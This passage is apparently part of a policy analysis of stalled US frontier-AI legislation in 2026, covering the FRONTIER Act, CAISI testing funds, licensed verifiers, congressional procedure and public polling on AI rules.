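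Money is one limit on the bills. CAISI, the government's testing center, had no funding of its own unless Congress provided it, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. The June draft offered $300 million for three years of work, which is less than two days of Anthropic's revenue. The July bill provides only fees to cover the cost of registering developers. Congress could supply the money in a separate spending bill, but a later Congress could take it away.

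In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined a plan that would require companies to submit models to CAISI for testing but let them release a model if the center missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI could keep up, which depends on its staff. A longer deadline would give the center more time but would slow every company, including careful ones.

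Congress has underestimated this kind of work before. In 2022 it passed a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents. Four years later, the institute noted, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. The FRONTIER Act would give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to write rules for frameworks, verifiers and changes to models. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong essay, lists these duties and many others, including reviewing every incident report. The bill creates the under secretary's post in a single line of its definitions.

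Its sponsors' answer is to let private experts do most of the assessment. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers this the bill's great strength. He argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensed verifiers can keep up with changing methods better than technical standards written into law. The government would still need some of the same expertise to recognize a bad verifier. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. That may attract more firms to the work, but it removes one of their reasons to be careful, which the threat of losing a license would have to replace.

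The choice of agency matters too. The Energy Department runs laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has secure sites and staff with security clearances. The National Security Agency has deep expertise in hacking. Trahan prefers the Commerce Department, where she says the work is visible to the public "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus." Choosing Commerce would make it easier to hold officials to account, but the department would need to borrow experts from the other agencies for the most dangerous tests.

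Reporting rules can still be useful, because an agency with a small staff can receive incident reports, preserve logs and fine a company that hides an accident. Blocking models requires much more skill, because an official who cannot explain a decision will probably lose in court. Congress could begin with reporting and add the power to block models as the agency grows, but the agency might then be unready for the first serious emergency.

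### Why nothing has passed

As Speaker, Johnson decided which bills the House voted on, and he told CNN that he wanted a "partnership" with AI companies (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). House members can force a vote without the Speaker if 218 of them sign a discharge petition, as they did in November 2025 over the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein. Because Democrats were in the minority, a petition for an AI bill would have required at least a few Republicans to defy both Johnson and Trump. In September, the FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and another committee was also entitled to examine it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*).

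Committee chairs have similar power in the Senate. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, in September 2025. A year later, the bill's sponsors were still pressing party leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Leaders did not treat the matter as urgent. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had barely discussed AI rules at their policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon's warning.

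Warner tried to avoid the committees on 29 September by asking for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once if no senator objects. Two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate that week, Belmore reported. But Cruz objected to passing the AI bill that day, which was enough to stop it. The Senate never recorded how many other senators would have voted for it.

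Even a bill scheduled for a vote usually needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats, so a bill that every Republican supported would still have needed seven Democrats. This made preemption a particularly difficult obstacle, because removing it from a bill could lose Republican votes and keeping it could lose the Democratic votes the bill needed.

Trump could veto any bill that passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The Senate reached that margin on AI in 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, but that vote only removed a proposal and did not require senators to agree on a replacement. A president who calls the danger a hoax also makes members of his party less willing to spend time on a bill he might veto.

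Supporters of legislation also blocked one another. Gold and Wu reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate Commerce talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) described the bill as the most likely route to a law that year but found the negotiators divided over how far it should go. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that senators might not be able to introduce a bill before the election. Some in the industry also objected to the June House draft's "aggressive auditing regime," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

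Johnson's and Trump's opposition was probably the greater obstacle, because either could have stopped a bill that all these groups supported. But leaders also found it easy to wait while the groups demanding action could not agree on one bill.

### Public opinion and the new Congress

Polls suggest that voters would accept slower progress if it meant having rules. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules, and large majorities of both parties chose rules. The question combined catastrophic risk with data security, which many people care about for other reasons, so the result does not show that 80 percent want the government to have the power to block models. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half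 of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

Both surveys came before the attack on Hugging Face, and Roll Call wrote in September 2026 that the public was growing more skeptical of AI. A useful new poll would include questions about particular powers, such as a 45-day federal review, mention their drawbacks, and measure how much the issue affects people's votes. Even a large majority opinion on AI may not decide an election. In an Associated Press–NORC poll published on 1 October, only 17 percent of adults approved of Trump's handling of the cost of living, so voters had a strong reason unrelated to AI to reject Republicans.

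Democrats take control of both chambers when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Johnson will no longer choose what the House votes on. Cantwell, who favors independent testing, is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. The new chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's signature or 60 Senate votes. They could demand the OpenAI employees' emails about poor monitoring without waiting for the courts.

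Passing a law will still require Republican help. Democrats held 47 Senate seats before the election, and a majority leaves them well short of 60. Cruz or any other senator can object to a request for unanimous consent, and Trump keeps his veto. Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill he needs, such as one funding the government or the military, but he could refuse to sign it and blame them for the delay.

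Democrats also have to agree among themselves. In September, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI, although the party's AI commission had opposed her June draft. With control of the agenda, Democrats will have less reason to accept broad preemption, but Republicans will probably still ask for some preemption in return for the votes Democrats need. Narrow preemption that begins only when the federal duties do might satisfy enough members of both parties, but Trump would have to sign the bill.

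Schatz had suggested that Congress take up the issue in the weeks between the election and the new session. By early December 2026 none of these bills had become law.
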